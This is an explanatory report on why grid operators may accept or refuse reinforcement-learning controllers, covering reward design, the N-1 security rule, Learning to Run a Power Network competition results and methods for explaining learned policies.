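# Operator acceptance and explainability requirements for reinforcement-learning controllers in critical infrastructure

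## How a learned controller decides and what an operator answers for

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a controller by trial and error, usually in a simulator, to maximize its total numerical reward over time. Researchers and operating companies have tried it on power grids, air traffic, railways, chemical plants and cooling systems. Many of these are critical infrastructure, systems whose failure would endanger life or seriously disrupt society. Operators, the trained control-room staff who run these systems, decide on actions and answer for them. A learned controller is of little use there unless operators will act on its proposals or let it act.

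In advisory mode, the system recommends, and a person decides and acts. In closed-loop control, the system acts on the plant directly, with or without a person watching. There are grades in between. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020), from the research department of the French grid company RTE, borrow a scale from public transport that runs from 0 (manual operation) to 4 (unattended operation). They place the assistant they want for grid operators closest to 2 (semi-automatic).

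Adoption of RL on power grids has been slow. *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026) describes the use of deep RL, meaning RL with many-layered neural networks, in real control rooms as "virtually non-existent". The reason usually given is a lack of explainability, the degree to which someone can give the reasons for a system's output in a form that its audience can understand and use. Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini, in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, write that RL decisions are not intelligible to operators and therefore not acceptable to them. Butt and Schäfer (2024) make much the same argument in *Why Reinforcement Learning in Energy Systems Needs Explanations*. This explanation may well be right, but neither paper has data from operators, so it remains one hypothesis among others.

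### Reward, discounting and value

At each step, an RL controller receives a state, which describes the system at that moment, and outputs an action. The rule that maps states to actions is called the policy, and it is often a neural network with too many parameters for anyone to read. During training, a simulator takes each action and returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total future reward.

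In the grid tasks of Marzari and colleagues the state includes power injections, battery charge levels and the maximum output of generators. An action either reconnects equipment inside a substation or changes how much the generators produce. The controller acts every five minutes, typically for a simulated month, which comes to more than 8,000 decisions. The reward is a weighted sum of three terms:

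reward = 1.0 × survival + 0.5 × line loading + 0.5 × cost

The survival term is a constant for every step in which the grid stays up. The loading term penalises overloaded and disconnected lines and rewards spare capacity, and the cost term penalises departures from the planned generation schedule. The researchers found the weights by a tuning search, so how heavily an overload counts relative to a costly schedule change is an engineering choice. An operator who sees only the resulting action cannot see that weighting.

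Because an action now can pay off or do damage later, training aims at the discounted return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here R is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 and five-minute steps, a reward that comes an hour after the immediate one is multiplied by 0.9¹², so it counts about 28 percent as much. The value of an action in a given state is the expected return from taking it and then following the policy.

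Suppose the controller can take one of two actions and its discount factor γ is 0.9. The first action gives a reward of 10 now and 2 at the next step, so its value is 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 11.8. The second gives 4 now and 12 at the next step, so its value is 4 + 0.9 × 12 = 14.8. The controller takes the second action, even though its immediate reward is lower. Telling an operator that the action's value is 14.8 doesn't explain the choice, because very different outcomes can have the same value. A reward of 5.8 now and 10 next would also give 14.8. So would a loss of 5 now and a gain of 22 next, which in a control room could mean a few dangerous minutes followed by a comfortable evening. The value also doesn't show how much the choice depends on γ. If γ were below 0.6, the controller would take the first action.

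*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone that can fly up towards a treasure chest worth 4 points or down along a row of coins worth 1 point each. At a discount factor of 0.95, the value is 3.26 for flying up and 3.52 for flying down. These similar values do not show that one choice leads to a single late reward and the other to a series of small ones. Each value is a sum of expected rewards, and the individual rewards cannot be recovered from it. The paper therefore splits the value by time. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) instead splits it by type of reward, which shows trade-offs such as the one between safety margin and cost. Both approaches require changes to how the value is learned.

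Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, prove that some such change is unavoidable for at least one kind of question. They construct a tiny problem in which two different routes both end in a total reward of 2. The learned value of the starting point is 2 whichever route the controller is going to follow, so no method that works from that value alone can recover which future it stands for. The proof doesn't rule out running the finished policy in a simulator to see what it does, but the simulated outcome can differ from what training had built into the values. In blackjack, the researchers trained one controller on a small, fixed stock of past games. It stopped drawing cards too early, and a record kept during training showed that this was because its values rested on an inflated expectation of going over 21.

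An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what drove the controller's decision. A plausible explanation may not be faithful. For example, "Line 12 would have overloaded by six o'clock" may be true of the grid even if the overload risk played no part in the controller's decision.

### Models that engineers can read

Conventional automatic control gives an engineer more to inspect than a learned controller does. In model predictive control, a standard method in industry, a computer uses a mathematical model of the plant to calculate the best sequence of actions over the coming period, carries out the first part, and then recalculates with new measurements. The model, the objective and the constraints are all written down. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) points out that the quantities in a physical model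 have a meaning, so an engineer can directly set a limit on one of them, such as a maximum speed. The paper's comparison, which it calls simplified, describes constraint handling as inherent to model predictive control and "hard to achieve" in RL.

The same survey also covers the limits of model predictive control. The guarantees hold relative to the model, which may be wrong. For nonlinear problems the computing time often has no upper bound, and the solver may fail to return a usable answer, whereas the time a neural network needs is usually easy to bound. An engineer who uses a neural network as the predictive controller's model can also lose the readable quantities. Most of the head-to-head studies that Reiter and colleagues collected favour model predictive control when the model is known, and the claims for RL come mainly from settings that lack good models. If that pattern holds, RL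 is most attractive where engineers have no trustworthy model to inspect.

A model that is easy to read can still produce a result that is hard to explain. *Counterfactual Explanations for Power System Optimisation* (Fritz and Bukhsh, 2025) examines a network with only five nodes and five generators, using a linear programme that minimises cost, one of the simplest kinds of optimisation. Each generator can produce up to 500 megawatts. The cheapest, at 10 dollars per megawatt, produces 233.8, while one that costs 30 dollars produces 485.9. Congested lines must be the reason, but four lines are congested, and the solution does not show which of them matters. Fritz and Bukhsh therefore look for the smallest change in demand that would raise the cheapest generator's output to 400 megawatts, and find that it is 50 megawatts more demand at a single node. That change relieves a different line from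 the one that is most costly according to the solver's sensitivity figures.

An optimiser can be fully open to inspection while the link from its inputs to a particular result stays obscure. *A Framework for Data-Driven Explainability in Mathematical Optimization* (2023) suggests that explanation has received little attention in the field because experts already regard their models as transparent. *A Framework for Inherently Interpretable Optimization Models* (2022) notes that the solver may still be a black box to planners and to the workers who carry out a plan. *Feature-Based Interpretable Surrogates for Optimization* (2024) adds that people are reluctant to use decision models that are hard to understand, even when the models demonstrably improve decisions. Yet power companies rely on optimisation software every day, so opacity to the user cannot be a sufficient reason to keep a tool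 out of a control room. An optimiser also comes with a written list of constraints, and an engineer can check any answer against that list, however the solver arrived at it.

### What the operator has to answer for

Marot and colleagues describe grid operators as highly trained engineers who reroute power, handle maintenance outages and, above all, prevent blackouts. Learning a different system can take an operator months. Operators have dozens of screens and forecasts in five-minute steps for the next few hours, but little software that recommends actions. When they see a problem coming, they look for a remedy mostly by hand and from experience, then test it in a simulator before acting. Switching a line is quick, but starting a power station can take hours, so the operator has to commit to it early.

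The hard rule at the centre of this work is the N-1 criterion. The European Union's guideline on electricity transmission system operation, Regulation 2017/1485, defines it as requiring that, after the loss of an element, those still in operation can cope with the new situation without violating security limits. Suppose two parallel lines rated at 100 megawatts each carry 60. Neither is overloaded, but if one trips the other has to carry 120, so the grid is already in breach. Operating companies must keep a list of such contingencies, simulate each one, and prepare remedies for those they could not otherwise absorb in time. The rule has exceptions, for example during switching sequences and, unless a member state decides otherwise, where the consequences would stay local, but there is no exception for saving money. In a reward like the one above, by contrast, an overload is a penalty that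 a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh, and no term accounts for what would happen if one more line were lost. Simulated outages during training may teach the policy to leave a margin, but the reward does not require it to.

The guideline also bars anyone from working unsupervised in real-time operation without certification. Certification follows a formal assessment and lasts at most five years before the company has to extend it. Training must cover stress, behaviour in critical situations and responsibility. Marot and colleagues insist that operators remain responsible for running the system, whatever assistance the software gives.

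Sometimes operators have no time for any of this. On 28 April 2025 the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout in Spain* reports a timeline in which 2.2 gigawatts of generation dropped out within 20 seconds from 12:32:57. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, by ENTSO-E, the European association of transmission companies, puts the total blackout at 12:33. Operators had very little time to act, and a 49-member expert panel then took until March 2026 to establish the causes.

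In those seconds, protection devices and automatic load shedding acted without human intervention. EU law requires automatic protection, with settings that the operating company specifies beforehand and reviews at least every five years. Control-room staff therefore already work with closed-loop systems whose trigger conditions they know in advance. Pressure for more automation is growing because solar and wind plants connected through power electronics lack the heavy spinning machines that used to slow disturbances. The relevant frequency changes now take hundreds of milliseconds instead of seconds, according to *Generative Autonomous Grid Control*.

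### Different questions from different people

An explanation of a learned controller can be local or global. A local explanation accounts for one decision, such as why the controller chose a particular switching action at 14:05, given the flows at that moment. A global explanation describes how the whole policy behaves across the situations it may meet. An operator with three minutes left to act needs a local explanation. An engineer deciding whether to install the controller needs a global one, because nobody can review 8,000 decisions one at a time.

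An interpretable model, such as a small decision tree, is simple enough to read directly. For an opaque model, a second method can produce a post-hoc explanation of its output, and this explanation can also take the form of a tree. *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* (2026) uses simplified trees and a ranking of influential inputs to describe a learned policy. If the neural network still controls the system, such a tree may be unfaithful to the network's policy. Using the tree as the controller removes this risk because the tree is then the policy, though performance may suffer. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) argues for interpretable models because engineers must be able to "inspect and challenge" an action on the grid.

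Different people need different explanations of a controller's decision. Operators want to know, in time to act, what the action will do, which limits it touches and what happens if they decline it. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, holds that power-system operators also need the assumptions and the computational path behind a recommendation. That seems right for planning work but optimistic for an emergency, when operators have little time. Engineers want to know the conditions under which a policy fails. Investigators most need a faithful explanation, because a plausible but false account of a failure will lead to the wrong repair; Butt and Schäfer list the investigation of damage among their reasons for wanting explanations. Regulators may ask about single decisions as well as the system. Fritz and Bukhsh report that Great Britain's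 grid operator publishes a dataset of its balancing actions, with the reasons and the rejected alternatives, amid complaints that it passes over cheaper offers.

### Six possible reasons for refusal

An operator may reject a learned controller's proposal for one or more of the following reasons. They can be told apart because they call for different remedies.

1. Opacity: the operator cannot see why the controller proposes the action. If this is the main obstacle, a faithful and timely explanation should be enough to make good advice acceptable.
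2. Unfamiliar strategy. A policy that grew up in a simulator may solve a problem in a way no operator would, as with the action that pays 4 now for the sake of 12 later. Someone can understand such a move perfectly and still not want it. Researchers call the match between the machine's way of solving a problem and the operator's own way strategic conformance. If conformance is what counts, operators should accept even unexplained advice when it resembles their own plan.
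3. Lack of guarantees. Standard RL maximises reward on average and gives no hard assurance against a catastrophic action, as *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) stresses. The remedy proposed there is a runtime safeguard, a separate mechanism that keeps a controller within set limits or hands control to a person or a conventional controller. A safeguard can work without anyone understanding the policy behind it.
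4. Doubt about unseen conditions. According to Reiter and colleagues, RL policies behave hardly predictably outside the range of their training. Researchers do test for this: *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (2026) examines a frozen policy under stronger uncertainty about demand than it met in training. But a test covers the conditions that somebody thought of, and ENTSO-E calls the Iberian blackout the first of its kind.
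5. Accountability. The operator will have to justify the action to a supervisor or an inquiry, and "the system recommended it" may not do. An explanation helps here only if it is one the operator can repeat and defend. A clear rule about who answers for what might help more.
6. Threat to skill or role. Marot and colleagues count overreliance and deskilling among the most damaging risks for control rooms, since staff who lean on recommendations gradually lose the knowledge they need on the day the system fails. Operators may fear that, or may simply fear for their jobs. Better explanations would not obviously reassure them on either count.

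The reasons are partly linked. For instance, opacity makes the lack of guarantees worse, because nobody can determine the limits of a policy's behaviour by inspecting its neural network. Marzari and colleagues note that small changes in the input can make such a network choose an unsafe action, and that proving no such changes exist is computationally intractable during training.

This is also why operators are sometimes right to refuse a proposal. An operator who has a tested remedy available, and no time to run a strange proposal through the simulation tool in conditions the policy may never have been trained on, should use the tested remedy. Operators can also err through overreliance, which means following a machine's advice when it is wrong. A persuasive explanation can produce overreliance as easily as justified trust, particularly if the explanation is unfaithful. Acceptance rates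 alone are therefore a poor measure of success, so an experiment has to include some bad advice and count how often people follow it.

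## Grid agents in the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions

Much of the research on RL for transmission grids comes from Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions that the French grid company RTE started in 2019 and later ran with partners from research and industry. Entrants submit a program, called an agent, that has to keep a simulated grid running. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) rules out training on the physical network because RL improves by trial and error. Since 2020 the competitions have used Grid2Op, RTE's open-source simulator, which many researchers outside the competitions also use.

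### Two ways to relieve an overloaded line

At every five-minute step, the agent receives data on the whole grid, including the flow on each line and the production and consumption at each node. The agent then chooses an action, and a power-flow calculation determines its effect. A line that stays above its thermal limit for too long (15 minutes in one edition) disconnects automatically. Its power then shifts to the remaining lines, which may overload in turn. The run ends in failure when consumers lose supply or part of the grid splits off.

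An agent can deal with an overload by redispatch, which means changing how much the generators produce. The operating company has to pay for these departures from the planned schedule. The agent can instead take a topology action, which changes how the grid's elements connect, either by switching a line on or off or by rearranging connections inside a substation. Each substation in Grid2Op has two busbars, the conductors to which lines, generators and loads attach. When everything is on one busbar, the substation acts as a single node. Moving some elements to the other busbar splits it into two nodes, which changes the routes power takes through the network. Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, say that topology actions cost almost nothing because the switches already exist.

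The difficulty is the number of options. Ten elements on two busbars allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 assignments, but swapping the two busbars makes no electrical difference, so only 2⁹ = 512 are distinct. Some of them are unusable, for example because they put a generator on a busbar with no line attached. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that excludes these. For a substation with six lines, two generators and two loads, it leaves 2⁹ − 2⁴ − 1 = 495. The larger test grids in *RL2Grid* include substations with more than 65,000 possible configurations.

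The number of possible arrangements grows much larger when changes at several substations are combined. *Potential and challenges of AI-powered decision support for short-term system operations* (Viebahn, Naglic et al., 2022) describes a small part of the Dutch grid in which the company TenneT let a program control only seven substations. About 200 arrangements differ from the normal one at a single substation, about 15,000 at two and about 600,000 at three. Checking the 600,000 would take about a week at one second per power-flow calculation.

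### How the winning agents worked

The first competition, in 2019, used a grid with 14 substations and allowed only topology actions. The grid grew to 36 substations in 2020, and then to 118 in one of the two tracks of a competition held that year at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of that competition. In the robustness track, a simulated opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. In the adaptability track, agents faced shares of renewable energy that their designers did not know in advance. An agent's score was its average over 24 simulated weeks. For each week, it scored 0 for doing nothing and 80 for getting through the week, with up to 20 more points for lower operating costs.

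A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both tracks, with 59.26 and 51.06 points. Simple search programs first cut the agent's options from more than 70,000 discrete actions to 1,000. A neural network with a few million parameters then assigned probabilities to those actions in the current state. Finally, the agent simulated the most probable candidates and carried out the one that looked least risky for the lines. The team trained the network with an evolutionary method, which repeatedly alters the parameters and favours variants that score better. The reward was how long the grid survived.

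Four of the top five teams in each track used RL. All of the top ten, with or without RL, chose from a reduced set of actions and simulated candidate actions before taking one. Marot and colleagues comment that the teams with RL agents did not completely trust RL decisions alone. Most teams also added rules of thumb, such as doing nothing while no line was near its limit and returning to the original configuration when possible.

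It is hard to say how much of the success is due to RL. The runner-up in the robustness track, from Huawei, first built an agent that searched a list of about 200 actions without any learning, and it scored 40 to 45. A network trained to imitate that agent scored 40, and RL then raised the network's score to nearly 50. The second-place program in the adaptability track had no learned policy. It simulated 200 actions from an ordered list and scored 49.32, less than two points behind Baidu. In 2022 the winner combined a neural network with tree search, which tries out sequences of actions in the simulator. According to van der Sar and colleagues, the agents in second and third place that year used no learning.

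Parts of such an agent are easy to inspect. An engineer can review a list of 200 switching actions and remove the unacceptable ones. The simulation check resembles the tests operators already run before applying a remedy. The neural network that ranks the actions is opaque, but if the ranking adds only a few points, an operating company could reasonably choose to do without it.

### Grid benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

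Those scores are now out of date, and researchers have largely solved the smallest grid. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) tested a tree-search agent on the 14-substation grid over simulated periods of four weeks. The agent kept the grid running for 98.43 percent of the time on average, compared with 91.80 percent for the best earlier type of agent they tested and 10.5 percent for doing nothing. The simplest reward worked best, giving 1 for every step in which the grid is up and 0 otherwise. In a separate comparison, search without guidance from a learned policy or value did about as well as search with it, and needed less training. Zetto and colleagues suggest that the "intelligence" in grid control may lie more in the search and in physics-based rules than in the learned policy.

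Standard RL algorithms did much worse on larger grids in RL2Grid, a benchmark that Marchesini and colleagues designed with grid companies. It measures what fraction of a month an agent keeps the grid running. With a few built-in rules, the algorithms reached 0.99 on 14 substations, but on the grids with 36 and 118 substations, none of those tested with topology actions got above 0.29. These were basic algorithms with limited computing time and only 50 actions to choose from, so a specialised agent might do much better. Marchesini and colleagues also tested an agent that had to learn to respect operating limits as explicit constraints. Even on the small grid, it ran the system badly and still broke the limits often.

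MARL2Grid-TR, a benchmark published in January 2026, has several agents share control of a grid. *PowerZooJax*, a benchmark from September 2026, lists it as a predecessor. Real transmission grids have hundreds to thousands of nodes, so even the largest RL2Grid test grid is small by comparison.

### Why operators might refuse good switching advice

Even if an agent kept a large simulated grid running, its proposals would look odd in a control room, partly because they may come in series. The three best agents in the 2020 robustness track changed one substation and then did nothing more in over 70 percent of their interventions. But more than a fifth of the Baidu agent's interventions took two or three changes, and its longest took six. The third-place agent produced series of up to 15 changes across up to seven substations. Since Grid2Op allows one substation change per step, an operator carrying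 out 15 changes would be switching for over an hour. Marot and colleagues guess that operators might prefer the Baidu agent's medium-length series, but they did not ask any operators.

A series can also be hard to judge while it is under way, as the TenneT example shows. The simulation covered a sunny day in the near future, with overloads from new solar parks. A "greedy" program, which picked the best single change for each moment, reduced the overloads but could not remove them. An RL agent removed them by reconfiguring two or three substations, where no single reconfiguration would have been enough. The agent must at some point have passed over the best action for that moment, or it would have behaved like the greedy program. An operator checking each step separately in a simulation tool would see a better-looking alternative at that point. To accept the step, the operator would have to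 accept the whole plan and the forecast of sunshine and demand behind it.

Operators also have few precedents for such plans. Marchesini and colleagues write that operators change the topology by hand, based on past practice, and prefer to keep the starting topology in normal conditions. Successful agents in their tests tended to reconfigure the grid actively. *Power Grid Topology Control* (Han, Xu and Hill, 2026) calls the flexibility of network topology "highly underutilized" and treats the move from one topology to the next as a separate problem, which becomes important when switching is frequent. Han and colleagues say that circuit breakers can often withstand tens of thousands of operations, but Marchesini and colleagues report a debate about how often equipment can switch without degrading.

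The moves that operators find unfamiliar may be the valuable ones. Zetto and colleagues' agent learned faster and more stably with 203 possible arrangements than with a stricter selection of 82. They attribute this to heavy pruning, which removes unconventional arrangements that the grid needs in extreme situations. If that is right, restricting an agent to moves that operators already know would make its advice easier to accept but less useful in those situations.

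The most serious objection is to the simulator, whose basic rules do not include the N-1 rule that operators have to meet. The opponent in later competitions encourages agents to be cautious, but it attacks one line at a time from a short list, so an agent can pass the test without being secure against every possible loss. Grid2Op also controls voltage and balances generation with demand automatically. Marchesini and colleagues, who include Grid2Op's developers, list further gaps. Real operators cannot connect every element to every busbar. They try to prevent overheating at all costs, while the simulator lets a line overload and then disconnects it. The data are realistic but synthetic.

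An operator who knows this has good reason to distrust a proposal even when the agent's reasoning is explained, because a perfectly faithful explanation might only confirm that the agent had optimised survival under the simulator's rules. Explanations do help with accountability. Viebahn and colleagues argue that operators work in a highly regulated industry and must be able to justify what they do. They therefore want explanations in advance, especially for unexpected proposals, and afterwards for actions that turned out to be inappropriate. These arguments come from researchers, some of whom work for grid companies. The competitions collected no evidence on whether operators accept or refuse agents' proposals.

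### The assistant that RTE's researchers want

RTE's own researchers do not want a competition-winning agent to run the grid. In their 2020 proposal for an operator's assistant, Marot and colleagues argue that running a grid requires coordination, responsibility, accountability and explainability, which only people can reasonably provide today. They also argue that existing optimisation tools are poorly accepted partly because they do not take account of operators' experience and preferred way of thinking. This is the second of the six reasons for refusal, unfamiliar strategy, and the remedy would be a tool that adapts to its users.

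The researchers' proposal centres on what they call hypervision. A hypervision interface would replace today's many screens with a ranked list of tasks, each with the relevant information and recommendations. Operators could steer the assistant as well as receive its advice. The researchers hope that operators could then use the grid's flexibility at least twice as much as they do today.

An assistant of this kind does not have to solve every problem, but it should be able to alert the operator when it cannot solve one. The next competition focused on this idea.

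### The competition on trust

Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, describe the 2021 edition, which attracted 100 participants. Agents again had to run the 36-substation grid through 24 simulated weeks, with an opponent that disconnected a line about once a day for two to eight hours. This time they also had to raise an alarm when heading for a failure they could not prevent, and to identify which of three areas the problem was in.

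The organisers limited how often an agent could raise alarms, because an agent that raised them constantly would have warned of every failure. Each agent had an attention budget, which represented the time and concentration of an imaginary operator. Each alarm used 1 unit, and the budget recovered by 1.5 units a day while the agent raised no alarms, up to a maximum of 3. An agent with a full budget could therefore raise three alarms in a row, and then had to wait 16 hours before raising another.

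The alarm score for each week depended on what happened:

- If the grid survived, the agent got 100 points.
- If the grid failed without a valid alarm, the agent lost 200 points.
- If the grid failed after a valid alarm, the score depended on timing and location.

An alarm was valid if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure. The organisers considered anything later useless to an operator, who needs time to study the problem, and anything earlier too unspecific. The ideal was 35 minutes. The paper gives this formula, with the lead time in minutes:

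alarm score = 100 × (1 − |35 − lead time| / 25) × area factor

The area factor is 1 for the right area and 0.67 for a wrong one. If an agent had raised several valid alarms, the best one counted. An alarm raised 45 minutes ahead for the wrong area should earn 100 × 0.6 × 0.67, or about 40 points, but the results table gives 56 for an alarm with that lead time. This and the other published values fit the formula if the timing term, |35 − lead time| / 25, is squared, so the organisers probably used that more lenient version.

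The alarm score made up 30 percent of the total, and the cost of operating the grid, including blackouts, made up the other 70 percent. The preprint, *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021), shows the top of the final leaderboard:

| Agent | Total | Operation | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xd_silly | 57.45 | 59.80 | 51.94 |
| SupremaciaChina | 47.63 | 54.69 | 31.17 |
| maze-rl | 46.81 | 54.18 | 29.61 |
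| IndigoSix | 33.75 | 45.57 | 6.17 |
| lujixiang | 27.90 | 42.21 | −5.50 |

The two best agents each kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner gave a valid alarm before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four. Most of the failures without a valid alarm came soon after the opponent disconnected a high-voltage line. The agents did raise an alarm in these cases, but only about ten minutes before the failure.

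The agents' alarms were less accurate about location than about timing. If the squared formula is the right one, only one of the nine valid alarms named the correct area. Some of the good timing may also have been luck. In two of the weeks that both agents failed, their last alarms came at about the right moment, but Marot and colleagues point out that the agents had no budget left by then and would probably have raised more alarms if they could. The researchers conclude that the agents "cannot yet be considered trustworthy enough".

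False alarms are a further weakness, which the scoring rule partly hides. An agent that got through the week received its 100 points however many alarms it had raised, so a false alarm only used up some of its budget. The winner raised an average of 0.63 alarms a day, or about 80 alarms for eight failures over the roughly 130 days it kept the grid running. One alarm every day and a half is not a heavy burden, but an operator who found that nearly all of them were false might well stop taking them seriously.

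The competition could not detect such a reaction because no operators took part in the scoring. It modeled the operator's attention as a number that rose and fell by a fixed rule. Alarms had no effect on the simulated grid because nobody was there to take over. The scores therefore measure how well an agent predicts its own failure. This ability is useful in an assistant, and it addresses doubts about unseen conditions more directly than an explanation of a single action would. An operator could rely on a well-calibrated alarm without understanding the policy. The competition did not test whether real operators would trust an agent more because of its alarms, or whether they could rescue the grid in 35 minutes.

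The winning agent searched for sequences of up to four actions and raised an alarm when it found none that would relieve an existing overload. An operator can easily understand that kind of alarm. The runner-up combined fixed rules with a learned estimate of whether an alarm was appropriate. Neither agent's alarms relied much on a neural network's confidence in its own output.

Marot and colleagues then tested simple alarm rules. The first raised an alarm whenever one line was out of service and another was overloaded. They paired it with two agents, a passive one that never acted and an active expert program that tried to solve problems. Both agents failed in all 24 test scenarios. The rule gave a successful alarm in 14 scenarios for the passive agent and in 10 for the active one. A second rule, which also simulated the loss of each line the opponent might attack, raised these numbers to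 21 and 13. The passive agent's failures are easier to predict because they depend only on the grid, while the active agent's also depend on whether its next actions will work. A warning system for a capable controller therefore has to model the controller as well as the grid.

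## Methods for explaining a learned controller, tried on voltage control

An alarm lets an operator know when to doubt an agent, but not why the agent proposed a particular action. Several methods explain the action itself. Voltage control is a good problem for comparing them because it is small enough to follow in detail and *XRL-LLM* (2026) applied one of the most popular methods to it.

### From input scores to sentences

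The study simulates a distribution network, the local grid that delivers electricity to consumers. It has 33 buses, the nodes where lines and loads connect. The voltage at each bus should stay within 5 percent of its nominal value, but heavy demand lowers it, most of all at buses far from the substation. The controller has nine options. It can switch either of two capacitor banks on or off, move the taps of either of two transformers up or down, or do nothing. Switching a capacitor bank raises or lowers the voltage nearby, and moving a transformer's taps changes the voltage on its section of the network.

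The policy is a small neural network whose inputs are the 33 voltages and the settings of the four devices. The researchers trained it with proximal policy optimisation, a standard RL algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update. The reward penalises voltage deviations, buses outside the limits and switching. In 50 test episodes, the controller reduced the number of buses outside the limits by 90.5 percent on average, and in 58 percent of the episodes it cleared every violation. Under the heaviest demand, it cut the average number of buses outside the limits from 22.6 to 3.2.

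The explanation of a decision takes three further steps:

1. A program called KernelSHAP gives each of the 37 inputs a score for its influence on the chosen action.
2. The system keeps the three inputs with the largest scores.
3. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, receives these scores together with the voltages, the action and background knowledge about the network, the devices and the voltage limits. It writes a short text for the operator about the situation, the reason for the action, the expected effect and what to watch.

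GPT-4o-mini both wrote these texts and rated them from 1 to 5 for accuracy, actionability, completeness and conciseness in 30 scenarios. No grid operator or other person rated them. The texts averaged 4.13, compared with 3.09 for sentences from a fixed template and 2.46 for the bare scores. The largest gain over the template was in actionability, at 4.29 against 2.35. The paper defends the automated judge as a practical substitute for people and cites a correlation of 0.514 with human ratings. That correlation was measured on summaries of texts, and a moderate correlation there is weak evidence of whether an operator would find a text about a capacitor bank useful.

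### How Shapley values work

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff fairly among players. To explain a policy, researchers treat its inputs as the players. The payoff v(C) is the policy's output, such as the probability of the chosen action, with only the inputs in the set C available. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give this formula for the score of input i:

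φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! × (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

The sum runs over every set C of inputs that does not contain i, where |C| is the number of inputs in C and n is the total number of inputs. The result is the average amount that input i adds to the output, over all the orders in which the inputs could become available.

Suppose a policy has only two inputs, voltages A and B. Measured from a baseline with neither input, the probability of switching on a capacitor bank rises as follows:

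- v(none) = 0
- v(A) = 0.3
- v(B) = 0.1
- v(A, B) = 0.6

If A comes first, it adds 0.3 and B then adds 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. If B comes first, it adds 0.1 and A then adds 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. A's score is the average, (0.3 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.4, and B's is (0.3 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.2. The two scores add up to the whole effect, 0.6. Together the inputs add 0.2 more than the sum of what each adds alone, and the method splits this surplus equally.

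Shapley values are popular because they are the only scores that meet four reasonable conditions. The scores add up to the total effect, inputs with equal contributions get equal scores, an input that never changes the output gets zero, and the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of the two models' scores.

Calculating exact Shapley values is usually impractical because the computation required grows exponentially with the number of inputs (*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). The voltage controller's 37 inputs form 2³⁷ sets, or about 137 billion, and *XRL-LLM* estimates the scores from 80 samples per decision. To simulate a missing input, KernelSHAP fills in values from a small collection of other grid states. Because the voltages of neighbouring buses rise and fall together, this can produce combinations that could never occur.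 The scores then partly reflect how the policy reacts to grid states that cannot occur.

### What the scores leave out

Suppose the voltage at bus 30 gets the highest score for the decision to switch on a capacitor bank. The score indicates that this measurement influenced the policy, but it doesn't explain why the voltage is low, which may be due to demand elsewhere on the line.

The score also does not show what will happen after the switch. Beechey and colleagues criticise earlier uses of Shapley values in RL for this omission, and propose separate calculations for the policy's behaviour, its outcomes and its predictions.

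The score also does not show why the controller did not take any of the other eight actions. The low voltage may have raised the probability of a tap change almost as much as it raised that of the chosen action. Butt and Schäfer call rankings of inputs "interpretations" and reserve the term "full explanations" for accounts that also cover why the controller did not act differently.

In *XRL-LLM*, the language model fills these gaps from its general knowledge of power systems. For instance, it uses this knowledge, rather than the policy or a simulation, to state the expected effect of an action. Other methods get this information from the controller or the simulator.

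### Splitting the reward into named parts

If the reward has several terms, the value of an action, usually written Q, splits into one part for each term. For the voltage controller, this would give:

Q = Q(deviation) + Q(limits) + Q(switching)

The split is exact as long as every part assumes the same policy afterwards. Here is an invented example for a moment of high demand:

| Action | Deviation | Limits | Switching | Total |
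|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch on capacitor bank | −2 | −3 | −1 | −6 |
| Do nothing | −3 | −8 | 0 | −11 |

Switching is better by 5 in total. Only the parts show that nearly all of this advantage comes from keeping buses within the limits, and that it requires one switching operation. An operator who knows that the capacitor bank is due for maintenance can see that the controller gave wear little weight and overrule it for that reason.

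*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies such a split to a standard process-control problem. Two pumps feed four connected tanks, and the controller has to keep the water in the two lower tanks at set levels. Each pump affects several tanks, so improving the level in one can worsen it in another. A language model rewrites the reward function's code to return each part separately. A simulator then runs the policy forward and records the parts at each step, so the controller does not need retraining. As in Yau and colleagues' blackjack example, however, the simulated rewards may differ from the expected rewards learned in training.

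### Comparing the action with an alternative

People who ask why a controller did something often have an alternative in mind. A contrastive explanation answers "why this and not that?" The user names the alternative, and the program works out what would follow from each choice and displays the differences in future states and rewards.

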